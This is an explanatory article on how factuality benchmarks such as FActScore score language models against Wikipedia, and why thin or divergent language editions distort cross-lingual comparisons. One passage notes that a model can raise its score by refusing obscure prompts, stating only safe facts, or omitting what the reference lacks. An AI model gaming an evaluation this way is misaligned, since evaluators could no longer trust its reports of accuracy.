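# What factuality benchmarks measure when reference corpora differ across languages

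## How a factuality benchmark turns a reference text into a score

A factuality benchmark estimates how often a language model states falsehoods. Evaluators give the model questions or writing tasks, check the claims in its answers against a reference (text or data they trust, most often Wikipedia) and report the share that pass. They developed the best-known tests in English and have since adapted them to many other languages. Scores tend to be lower in languages with less text online.

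Suppose a model writes a short biography of a Bengali novelist, in Bengali, and correctly says that she taught at a girls' school. The Bengali Wikipedia page about her is four paragraphs long and doesn't mention the school. The benchmark finds no support for the sentence and counts it as a hallucination, the field's word for a falsehood that a model presents as fact. The final score doesn't distinguish this true sentence from one the model made up.

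The same thing happens in English. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT biography of Hibo Wardere that mentioned her memoir *Cut*. The book exists, and Google Books lists it, but Wikipedia didn't mention it, so the claim counted against ChatGPT.

### Short questions and long answers

Most factuality tests are one of two kinds. In a short-answer test, the evaluators fix one correct answer to each question in advance. For example, the answer to "In what year did she publish her first novel?" might be 1958. A judge, either a person or another model, compares the tested model's answer with the correct one. SimpleQA works this way, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) lists it as a test of short-form accuracy.

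The reference matters here before the model sees anything, because the question writers take their answers from it. For *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026), researchers turned every claim in an article into a question, with the claim itself as the correct answer. A claim that the reference lacks can never become a question, so a thin reference narrows such a test without marking any true answer wrong. (An error in the reference is another matter: it becomes an error in the answer key.)

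A long-answer test asks for something like a biography and lets the model choose what to include, so evaluators can't write an answer key in advance. Instead, they split the finished answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each one against a reference text. A true claim can be marked wrong if the reference omits it. FActScore is the best-known test of this kind, and researchers still use modified versions of it. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) uses one to check answers, some of which are in Chinese.

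### FActScore step by step

Min and colleagues built the test around biographies, which consist largely of dates, places and jobs that a reader can check. From Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, they drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread over four world regions and five levels of prominence. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name, and set aside the responses in which a model declined to answer.

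A language model (in 2023, OpenAI's InstructGPT) then breaks each sentence into atomic facts. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The boundaries between facts are partly subjective, though. When human annotators reviewed InstructGPT's lists, they merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%.

A search program then looks for evidence in a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, split into passages of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each atomic fact, it fetches the five best-matching passages from the person's own page. Of 30 wrong verdicts by one automatic judge, 70% occurred because the fetched passages held no direct evidence. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* also uses other sources and computes three scores for each model: one from the subject's own page, one with search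 results added and one with linked pages added.

The judge receives the passages and the atomic fact, followed by the question "True or False?" Min and colleagues first had people check the facts, at about $4 per biography, and then used models instead.

The last step is an average. Write *y* for one answer, *n* for the number of atomic facts in it and *C* for the reference. The support score of that answer is

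f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / n

and the model's FActScore is the mean of f(y) over all the prompts it answered. With people as judges, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity's search assistant 71.5%. Those are systems from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are of interest mainly for how the method behaves.

The mean excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to answer about obscure names. It can also raise its score by including only facts it is likely to get right, because the formula measures precision and ignores omissions. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. They also state three assumptions: whether the reference supports a given fact is beyond dispute, all facts matter equally, and the reference does not contradict itself.

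Suppose the invented Bengali biography contains ten atomic facts.

| Atomic fact | Bengali Wikipedia page | Label | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1931 | Gives 1934 | Not supported | False |
| She was born in Barisal | Agrees | Supported | True |
| She was a novelist | Agrees | Supported | True |
| She wrote in Bengali | Agrees | Supported | True |
| Her first novel appeared in 1958 | Agrees | Supported | True |
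| That novel is set in a river port | Agrees | Supported | True |
| She taught at a girls' school | No mention | Not supported | True |
| She translated Chekhov | Agrees | Supported | True |
| She won a national literary prize | No mention | Not supported | False |
| She died in 1999 | Agrees | Supported | True |

Seven facts out of ten pass, so f(y) = 7/10, or 70%. Eight of the ten are true.

A bare share has an obvious loophole, which is that an answer consisting of one correct fact scores 100%. The code that Min (2023) released therefore includes an optional length penalty, which is on unless the user turns it off. If the number of facts *n* is no greater than a threshold γ (normally 10), the code multiplies the answer's score by

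p = exp(1 − γ/n)

and otherwise leaves it alone. At ten facts the exponent is zero, so p = 1 and the biography keeps its 70%. Had the model stopped after the first five rows of the table, four of its five facts would have passed, for 80%. But p would then be exp(−1), about 0.37, and the score would drop to 29%.

According to the package's page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, ten facts correspond to roughly two sentences, and the penalty usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged unless some of them consistently write very short answers. Such short answers can be the norm in some languages. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, had the multilingual model BLOOMZ-mt write biographies in 19 languages. The English ones averaged 2.64 sentences, the Thai ones 0.81 and the Ukrainian ones 0.40, with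 many of them empty or incomplete. BLOOMZ-mt is an old model by now, but wherever a model writes less in one language, the penalty widens the gap in scores, even if every fact it writes is true. The code returns the score both with and without the penalty, so a reader comparing languages needs to know which one the evaluators reported.

### Contradicted claims and unmentioned claims

The three failures in the table have two causes. The page contradicts the birth year and doesn't mention the school or the prize. FActScore labels all three "Not-supported", a label that Min and colleagues apply both to claims that Wikipedia contradicts and to claims for which it has no evidence.

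Kang and colleagues label facts that contradict the reference separately from facts that can't be verified. One of their example sentences describes Alessandro Del Piero as a former professional footballer from Italy who played as a forward, and gives a date and place of birth. Their annotators counted four facts in it. The reference supported the two about football and contradicted one of the birth details, and the annotators could not verify the other.

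Counting an unmentioned claim as an error can be reasonable. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the unsupported facts from Perplexity's assistant. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were judged against the whole page, usually because it would have mentioned the fact if it were true. For instance, one biography said the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. Inferring an error from such an omission is reasonable when the page is long and well kept, but a four-paragraph page also omits most of what is true about the person, so its omissions are very weak evidence. A reference's coverage, meaning the probability that it supports a true claim, therefore varies from page to page and from language to language.

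Researchers also distinguish faithfulness, which means keeping to a text the model was given, from factuality, which means being true of the world. A summary that stays within its source document is faithful even where the document is wrong. FActScore is an awkward mixture of the two. It is meant to measure factuality, and a model like ChatGPT in 2023 wrote its biographies from memory, without seeing the Wikipedia page, yet the judge treats that page as a document the model should have kept to. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) therefore classes FActScore as a method for detecting intrinsic hallucinations, meaning output that contradicts a given text.

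Min and colleagues explicitly define the score relative to a source that users consider trustworthy, rather than a single global truth. They judged English Wikipedia's coverage of people complete enough for the difference to matter little, but that judgement does not automatically apply to other languages.

### One encyclopedia per language

A language edition is one of Wikipedia's separately written encyclopedias, such as the Bengali Wikipedia; 348 are active as of December 2026. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* describes how the editions come to differ (Johnson and Lescak, 2022; both worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia). The editions share a few core policies, including neutrality and verifiability, but each community of editors otherwise has its own rules and habits. What counts as a reliable source can vary greatly between editions,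 and editors writing in a language with few digital sources have less to cite.

Editors write each Wikipedia language edition separately. They start some articles as translations, often from English, but nothing keeps the two texts consistent afterwards. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* reports on 427,898 questions written from claims in non-English editions, covering 49 languages. English Wikipedia, the largest edition, either lacks or contradicts the claims behind 81,490 of those questions (19%), which makes it an incomplete reference.

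Pew Research Center, using Wikimedia data, counted more than 66 million Wikipedia articles across all languages in December 2025, about 7 million of them in English. The article counts for individual editions a year later are as follows.

| Language edition | Articles | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 |
| Swedish | 2,631,616 | 4,643 |
| Spanish | 2,154,378 | 36,152 |
| Persian | 1,121,086 | 8,429 |
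| Chechen | 875,356 | 86 |
| Bengali | 193,830 | 1,748 |
| Swahili | 140,354 | 220 |

The Spanish edition has eleven times as many articles as the Bengali one, but article counts are a poor guide to how much an edition contains. Pew notes that bots, programs that create or edit pages automatically, have inflated the Swedish count, and the Chechen community seems too small to have written 875,000 articles by hand.

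The size of an edition also doesn't determine a language's resource level, a rough grade for how much digital text the language has. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) ran FActScore in 19 languages and graded each language by its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They graded Spanish and Chinese as high-resource, Persian and Hindi as medium, and Tamil and Swahili as low. Kang and colleagues put Persian in the low group, along with Russian and Korean. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern quite different languages from one paper to another.

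Evaluators still have good reasons to use Wikipedia. It is free to download and covers the same people in many languages. Its articles are supposed to cite their sources, so a person can check a doubtful claim. The main alternative is web search. SAFE, a later long-answer test, checks atomic facts against Google results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) finds that FActScore wrongly fails some supported facts. The same paper also criticizes SAFE's cost, because a long answer can contain hundreds of facts and each one goes through several steps.

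Johnson and Lescak point out that many large language models, perhaps all, learned from Wikipedia. A Wikipedia edition with little content can therefore lower a model's score in that language both because the model had less to learn from and because the judge has less to check its answers against.

### Four places where a gap can arise

Suppose a model's support score is 75% in Spanish and 60% in Bengali. This 15-point cross-lingual gap can come from the model, the reference, the questions or the judge. The model may recall fewer facts in Bengali, or fabricate more. The Bengali reference pages may omit more facts. The questions may also concern different subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, the Chinese prompts covered only subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page, so the Chinese and English averages may cover different subjects.

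Finally, the judge may be stricter or less competent in one language. Even in English, changing the models used for scoring can shift the result considerably. Min's code gives GPT-4's biographies 73.1% with ChatGPT as the judge and 59.9% with a judge built on Meta's LLaMA model. Lage and Ostermann replaced both the splitter and the judge with open models and got 50.1% for the same biographies. The ranking of the ten models they compared hardly changed, so the scores can still help someone choose between models in one language. A stable ranking doesn't help with comparing two languages, though, because a judge that is stricter in Bengali than in Spanish lowers only the Bengali score.

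## The difference between a supported claim and a true one

The invented Bengali biography scored 70%, although 80% of its facts were true. Four quantities describe the difference, there and in any other test that checks claims against a reference:

- S, the support score that the benchmark reports
- p, true precision: the share of the model's atomic facts that are true, whatever the reference says
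- c, coverage: the probability that the reference supports a true claim made by the model
- f, the false support rate: the probability that a false claim made by the model nevertheless passes as supported

Pick one of the model's atomic facts at random. With probability p it is true, and a true fact passes with probability c, so facts that are both true and supported make up p·c of the total. With probability 1 − p it is false, and a false fact passes with probability f, which adds (1 − p)·f. Every supported fact is either true or false, so

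S = p·c + (1 − p)·f

The ten facts of the biography fall into four groups.

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| True | p·c (7 facts) | p·(1 − c) (1 fact) |
| False | (1 − p)·f (0 facts) | (1 − p)·(1 − f) (2 facts) |

Eight of the ten are true, so p = 0.8. The page supports seven of those eight, so c = 0.875, and neither falsehood passes, so f = 0. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70. (FActScore averages over answers, so a fact in a short answer weighs more than one in a long answer. The formula still holds exactly if p, c and f use the same weights.)

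If the page had contained the same wrong birth year as the model's answer, one of the two falsehoods would count as supported, f would be 0.5, and the score would be 0.80. That equals the true precision, but only because an omission and a mistake in the reference cancel out. Mistakes of this kind occur in English too. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia sentence crediting Sajid Nadiadwala with several debut-director awards for the film *Kick*, when he had won one.

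The judge also affects c and f, because a supporting passage helps only if the judge recognises it. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two automatic judges over the same 2,000 claims. One marked 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

The following figures are invented. In the first comparison, a model is equally accurate in Spanish and Bengali, but the Bengali reference corpus covers less. In the second, the model is clearly more accurate in Bengali.

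| Invented comparison | Language | p | c | f | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spanish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.860 |
| 1 | Bengali | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.545 |
| 2 | Spanish | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.734 |
| 2 | Bengali | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.725 |

In the first comparison, the scores differ by 31.5 points even though accuracy is the same. In the second, 24% of the model's claims in Spanish are false, compared with 10% in the other language, but Spanish still scores slightly higher.

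When f is the same in both languages, the gap splits exactly into two parts:

S₁ − S₂ = (c̄ − f)·(p₁ − p₂) + p̄·(c₁ − c₂)

Here c̄ and p̄ are the averages of the two languages. The first part of the gap is model failure, which arises because the model is less accurate in one language. The second is reference failure, which is due to a less complete reference, provided the judge is equally good in both languages and the model's true claims are equally easy to find in a complete reference. In the second comparison, lower accuracy takes 11.55 points from Spanish and better coverage adds 12.45, which leaves it 0.9 points ahead.

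Thin coverage also makes improvements look smaller. If a model's true precision rises by ten points, its score rises by ten times (c − f), which is 9 points where coverage is 0.95 and 5.5 points where it is 0.60. A model that never stated a falsehood would score c, which is 60% with the Bengali reference from the first comparison.

### Working back from the score

An evaluator who knows c and f can solve the formula for true precision:

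p = (S − f) / (c − f)

For the first comparison this gives 0.81/0.90 in Spanish and 0.495/0.55 in Bengali. Both are 0.90, and the gap disappears.

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. A medical test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results isn't the share of people who are sick. The test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a real case, corresponds to c, and its specificity, the probability that a healthy person tests negative, corresponds to 1 − f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected estimate is 2.4%.

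*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is one of the recent papers that apply the method to AI judges. It shows that an uncorrected score overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. In the notation used here, the score equals the true accuracy when p = f/(1 − c + f). With f at 0.05, that point is 0.50 when coverage is 0.95 and 0.11 when coverage is 0.60, so a reference with low coverage understates the accuracy of almost any usable model.

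The correction is only as accurate as the values used in it. If an evaluator of the invented Bengali model estimates coverage at 0.65 instead of 0.60, the corrected precision is 0.825. An estimate of 0.55 gives 0.99, and 0.50 gives 1.10, which is impossible. Errors grow as c approaches f, because any error in the numerator is divided by c − f. A two-point error in the score shifts the estimate by about two points when that difference is 0.9, but by 20 points when it is 0.1. When c equals f, true and false claims pass equally often, so the score contains no information about accuracy.

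*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the error rates of a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, three of the four corrected rates were negative because the specificity estimate came from three labelled examples. The HIV estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people.

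Good estimates of c and f require a sample of claims whose truth someone has established without the reference. In one case Lee and colleagues work out, an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 such claims. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators to check Japanese answers against web sources. At that price, 200 claims cost $1,500 for each language, and possibly for each model.

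### Why coverage depends on the model

Coverage, c, is an average over the true claims that a particular model makes. Models make different claims, so an evaluator can't measure c once per language edition and reuse it. A model that learned about the Bengali novelist from her Wikipedia page will mostly repeat what the page contains. Another that learned about her from newspaper archives may mention the girls' school and lose points for it.

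In the extreme case, a model copies the reference word for word. Everything it writes counts as supported, including the reference's errors, so c, f and S are all 1 and the correction no longer works. Min and colleagues note that Perplexity's assistant should have scored perfectly if it had copied the right Wikipedia page.

Actual models fall somewhere in between, and developers can shift where they fall through training. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports that heavy training on rewritten Wikipedia text raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SimpleQA from 7.3 to 23.5. Much of that gain presumably reflects real knowledge. But in a long-answer test with Wikipedia as the reference, such training could raise both p and c, and the score alone wouldn't show how much of the gain came from each.

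Bengali gives direct evidence that coverage differs between models. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro write biographies, and native speakers checked the facts twice, once against a single Wikipedia page and once with the whole internet. Gemini Pro scored 57.8% with Wikipedia and 82.0% with the internet, while GPT-4 scored 61.2% and 97.5%. GPT-4's lead was therefore 15.5 points with the internet but only 3.4 with Wikipedia. If the internet verdicts are taken as the truth, these scores and the published agreement between the two rounds imply a coverage of about 0.69 for Gemini Pro and 0.62 for GPT-4. In Spanish, the same calculation gives about 0.90 for both models. GPT-4 may have had more knowledge that was missing from the Bengali pages.

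Changing the reference can also change how models rank. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) used English biographies to test training methods meant to reduce falsehoods. Models trained with two of the methods, FactGRPO and FLAME, scored below the untrained base model when web search was the reference and above it when Wikipedia was, although only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The choice of reference can also put human writers at a disadvantage. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), all five models scored higher than human summarisers when only the source document counted as evidence. The models kept closer to the document, and summaries were penalised for including accurate material from elsewhere.

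People who test search engines have long had a similar problem, since they often count unjudged documents as irrelevant. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) removed the documents that only one family of search models had found and treated them as irrelevant. This swapped 19 pairs of systems in the rankings, 18 of them on two of the four datasets.

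Wording similar to Wikipedia's doesn't guarantee a high score. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) compared articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory with those in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Grokipedia's wording was about twice as similar to Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia supported 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims and 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

A correction that ignores these differences can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind. These errors came from the judge, but the arithmetic is the same when they come from a reference, so an evaluator needs separate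 estimates of c and f for each model in each language, or evidence that they don't differ.

### Two labels or three

FActScore's two-label scheme resembles what database researchers call the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) uses the example of whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen. If the database doesn't list that citizenship, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". A three-way scheme (supported, contradicted, not found) keeps unknown claims separate from contradicted ones.

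Claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts usually far outnumber those it contradicts. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people check 320 claims against Google results. The annotators found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because only nine claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" label, so their published scores don't separate errors from failed searches.

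Saeed and Razniewski kept separate labels for supported, contradicted and undecided claims. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that have a Wikipedia page, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. They generated the articles by following links outward from one starting subject, and the subjects became more obscure along the way. Between the first and the sixth step, the supported share fell from 94% to 56% and the undecided share rose from 4% to 43%, while the contradicted share never went above 2%.

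They conclude that the model isn't stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that evaluators merely can't find evidence for its claims. The labels don't establish this, because invented claims also end up undecided. If a model invents a prize for a minor novelist, the reference will rarely contain a sentence saying she didn't win it. Even if the reference and judge make no errors, the labels only show that true precision lies between the supported share and the share not contradicted, which for GPT-5-mini is a range of 68.4% to 98.8%.

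Some evaluators reduce the range to one number by dropping the undecided claims and calculating the share of the remaining claims that are supported. For the invented biography this gives 7/8, or 87.5%, which is too high because the false prize is dropped along with the true teaching job. If the reference supports no false claims, this share equals true precision only when the reference contradicts false claims at the same rate as it supports true ones. Here it supports seven of the eight true claims but contradicts only one of the two false ones.

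The contradicted share also depends on the questions. Niwa and colleagues used questions about misleading claims that had circulated on Japanese social media, and their annotators labelled 13.1% of the models' claims as refuted and 29.2% as undecidable. Only 2 of the 1,913 claims had no candidate source, so almost all the undecidable claims were undecidable because the sources found didn't settle them.

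### Should a claim count if the user can't check it?

One principled argument for keeping two labels is that the support score measures what users need. Someone reading the novelist's biography can't tell the true teaching job from the false prize if neither appears in a source they trust. A claim like that is of little use to them even if it is true, and when a model makes many such claims, readers have to trust it without good reason.

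Judging claims by support rather than truth works well when the user has supplied the documents, because the user is asking what they contain and a true statement from elsewhere is a wrong answer. *VeriTrail* (2025), which tests whether models keep to a given set of articles, tells annotators to choose "insufficient evidence" even for the claim that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, if the articles don't say so.

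The case for using one Wikipedia page as the reference is much weaker for an open request like "Tell me a bio of", because readers can consult other sources. The native speakers hired by Vu and colleagues could confirm most of the Bengali claims that the Wikipedia page didn't support. They were paid to search, and a page in English doesn't help someone who reads only Bengali. But these limits are a reason to define the reference as the sources Bengali readers can use, which is a larger set than one Wikipedia page.

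Penalising every unsupported claim also gives developers a bad incentive. They could raise the Bengali score by training the model to omit whatever the Bengali Wikipedia omits, which would give the least information to readers who already have the smallest encyclopedia. Reporting claims not found in the corpus as a separate figure would still alert readers to them without counting them as false.

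Evaluators who want to measure checkability can open the sources a model cites and see whether they support the claim. The presence of a citation is a poor substitute for this check. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's assistant attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

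## How much the same article says in different Wikipedia editions

A page can support a true claim only if someone has put the fact on it, so coverage depends on what the editors in each language have written. When people compare the size of two reference corpora, they may mean any of three things:

- article coverage: the share of subjects that have an article at all
- article length: how much text each article contains
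- fact coverage: the share of a given set of facts that the article contains

These measures describe only the text, whereas c, the coverage in the score formula, also depends on which claims the model makes. Fact coverage is the closest to c, and equals it if the given facts are the true claims in the model's answers and the judge makes no mistakes.

If the invented Bengali novelist had no article, FActScore would have no page to fetch passages from, and the evaluators would have to leave her out or fail every claim about her. If she had a one-sentence article, she would stay in the test, but nearly every true claim about her would fail. Even a long article wouldn't help a judge check where she taught if it covered only the plots of her novels.

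### Why article counts mislead

The Cebuano Wikipedia, written in a language of the Philippines, is the second-largest edition, with 6,116,266 articles in November 2026. It has 245 active users, or about 25,000 articles per active user, compared with 29 in English and 111 in Bengali. Bots created nearly all of the articles. Sverker Johansson developed the most prolific bot, Lsjbot, for the Swedish edition. It isn't a language model, and it mostly produces articles about living organisms and places such as rivers and mountains. Millions of such articles are of little use for checking biographies. Johnson and Lescak describe typical bot text as standard sentences in which only the key facts change, such as a town's population, which a program can copy from a database.

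In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every non-English edition through filters that developers normally use on messy web text. The filters delete characters from the wrong script, then exact copies of other pages, then near-copies, meaning pages whose shared text makes up more than 85% of their combined distinct text. Together the filters removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, since most of the deleted pages were short.

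Almost all of the deleted articles were near-copies, and some of the largest editions lost the most. Cebuano lost 80% of its articles, Vietnamese 58%, Swedish 47% and Dutch 35%. By that count, the Swedish edition has about 1.4 million distinct articles instead of 2.6 million. Tatariya and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano, 90% in Waray (another Philippine language) and 68% in Swedish.

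Many smaller editions have a similar problem. Removing exact copies cut the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles by almost 60%, and many of the removed articles consisted of a single word, *Ìtokasí*, meaning "Reference". In the Dagbani edition, from northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places had identical text. Articles in the Northern Sámi edition average about 500 characters. An evaluator who checks only whether a subject has a page would accept all of these subjects, but would then find almost no support in those pages for what a model wrote.

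The audit measured repetition, but a repetitive page can still be a good reference. In the Pangasinan edition, also from the Philippines, the pages on several regions share one template and differ in the population, the number of households and the area. The filter treats them as near-copies, but each contains figures that a judge could use. Tatariya and colleagues tested their filters by training small language models in 50 languages with and without the deleted text. Both versions usually sorted texts by topic about equally well. This is good evidence that the deleted text adds little to training, but it doesn't show how many facts were deleted.

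A language's resource level doesn't predict these problems well. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four quality tiers, and the top tier included 113 editions in languages with very little digital text. Arabic was only in the second tier. Bengali ranks near the top on Depth+, an index of collaborative editing calculated from the numbers of editors, edits and pages. A small edition can therefore cover few subjects but have carefully written articles.

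How much an article appears to say also depends on how evaluators extract its text. Johnson and Lescak note that some editions increasingly fill parts of a page automatically, for example by inserting a town's population into the summary box. Readers see the number, but it isn't in the raw text that editors typed. A benchmark built from the raw text would mark a correct population as unsupported, and this would happen more often in editions that rely heavily on automatic filling.

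### How little the editions overlap

The smaller Wikipedia editions aren't subsets of the English one. *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0* (Hecht and Gergle, 2010) compared 25 editions from mid-2009, using the links between editions to group articles about the same subject. Over 74% of subjects had an article in only one language, and 6,966 subjects (0.12%) had one in all 25.

Some of those single-language articles may have had counterparts in other languages that weren't linked to them. To check, Hecht and Gergle asked bilingual people to search for counterparts, who found one for 2% to 8% of the articles, depending on the language. If the highest rate applied to every language, the single-language share would still be about 68%.

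The English edition had more than three times as many articles as the German one but covered only 51% of the German subjects. It covered 41% of the Japanese subjects and 75% of the Hebrew ones, its highest figure for any edition. The missing subjects were often locally important. Prinzipalmarkt, a central shopping street in Münster, had an article only in German, and the American country duo Big and Rich had one only in English. These percentages are out of date, since the English edition has grown from 3.0 million to 7.3 million articles.

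Evaluators can avoid missing articles by choosing subjects that every tested edition covers, but the contents of those articles still differ. Hecht and Gergle examined a sample of subjects with articles in all 25 languages. As a rough summary of each article's content, they listed the other subjects it linked to, leaving out dates. If A and B are the sets of links in two articles on the same subject, their overlap is

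overlap = (number of links in both A and B) / (number of links in the smaller set)

The mean overlap over more than 217,000 pairs was 0.41, meaning that the longer article contained on average 41% of the shorter one's links. If one article has 40 links and the other has 100, they would share about 16 at that rate, which is only 16% of the longer article's links. So even the longer article is usually missing much of what the shorter one contains.

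Some of this difference is only in the linking. The Spanish and German articles on psychology both discussed biology, but only the Spanish one linked to it, so the overlap in content must be higher than 0.41. Other differences were in the content itself, such as the Spanish article's section on Latin American contributions to psychology, which had links that the German article lacked.

Relatively few people carry facts from one edition to another. Hale (2013), in *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing*, followed 46 editions for about a month. Of the 55,568 registered users left after he excluded bots and people with very few edits, 15.4% edited in more than one language. About a quarter of those, or roughly 4% of all the users, always worked on the same articles in both languages. These figures are a lower bound, because he couldn't detect people who used different account names in different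 editions.

### Comparing articles fact by fact

Links are only a rough proxy for facts. Samir and colleagues developed InfoGap, a method that compares facts directly, and first applied it to biographies in English, French and Russian. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how InfoGap works and extends it to Chinese.

A language model first splits both articles into atomic facts. A second program converts each fact into a list of numbers, so that facts with similar meanings get similar numbers whatever their language. For each fact in, say, the French article, the program finds the three closest facts in the English one. The language model then checks whether the French fact follows from any of those three. If it doesn't, InfoGap records a gap in the English article.

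The statement that oolong is a semi-oxidised Chinese tea appears in more than one language edition of Wikipedia's article on oolong, but a statement about American restaurants serving it might appear only in the English edition.

The procedure is very close to FActScore, but it checks an article from another edition instead of a model's answer. The share of French facts that the English article supports is the English article's fact coverage, measured against the French one. Swapping the two articles gives a different number, because the French article may also omit much of what is in the English one.

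Samir and colleagues applied InfoGap to about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people and found large differences in factual coverage between the three languages. The English articles lacked some facts that would interest readers anywhere. For example, only the Russian article on Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, mentioned his connection with the war between Russia and Ukraine.

Facts with negative connotations were also more likely to appear in the Russian biographies. The earlier *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) similarly found that Russian articles about LGBT people were more negative than those about comparable non-LGBT people, while the English articles were not. The Russian articles about LGBT entertainers were close to neutral, but those about politicians, scientists and activists were significantly negative.

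Selective omission also makes coverage depend on which facts a model includes. If a Russian page omits achievements more often than scandals, an accurate biography about the achievements will score lower than an equally accurate one about the scandals. An edition's average fact coverage would not show this difference.

### What the English edition lacks

Wang and colleagues ran InfoGap on articles about five dishes and counted the facts in the Russian, French and Chinese articles that were missing from the English ones.

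| Dish | Missing facts found in Russian | In French | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener schnitzel | 65 | 20 | 62 |
| Peking duck | 13 | 23 | 69 |
| Paella | 28 | 62 | 52 |
| Philippine adobo | 21 | 15 | 84 |
| Injera | 10 | 14 | 8 |

The English articles were 1,000 to 2,000 words each, so they weren't especially short. The table lists 546 missing facts in total, although some may appear in more than one column.

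Wang and colleagues picked dishes for which InfoGap could find about 30 missing facts, so the five articles don't represent Wikipedia as a whole. They also give no totals for the foreign-language articles, so readers can't calculate what share of the facts English covers. InfoGap may also overcount missing facts, because it compares each fact with only three from the English article and could miss a match elsewhere in it.

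The Chinese edition supplies most of the facts missing from the English article on Peking duck, but it supplies even more on Philippine adobo, so an edition doesn't always add the most about dishes from its own region. The comparison left out the most obvious local edition for the other four dishes (German for schnitzel, Spanish for paella, Tagalog for adobo and Amharic for injera), so the English articles are probably missing more than the table shows.

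Hale summarises a more systematic study by Hecht and Gergle, which found that most editions gave more prominence to people, places and events from where their language is spoken. The effect was weaker in the Dutch and Swedish editions, perhaps because many of their editors also read English. An English reference is therefore probably least complete on the local people and places that Bengali or Swahili speakers would ask about.

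The editions also draw on different sources. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, analysed more than 5.4 million research articles that Wikipedia pages cite. Non-English editions cite 2.3 million articles (a little over 40% of the total) that the English edition doesn't. Two editions can support the same statement with different papers, so an uncited paper doesn't necessarily mean a missing fact. But this gap is consistent with the 49-language comparison described earlier, in which English lacked or contradicted 19% of the claims sampled from other editions.

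Combining several editions would increase fact coverage, but it would also bring in their mistakes. One of the facts WikiGap lists as missing from English is that Peking duck became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century. Cixi was born in 1835, so either the French article or the software that extracted the fact has the wrong century. Mistakes like this raise the false support rate.

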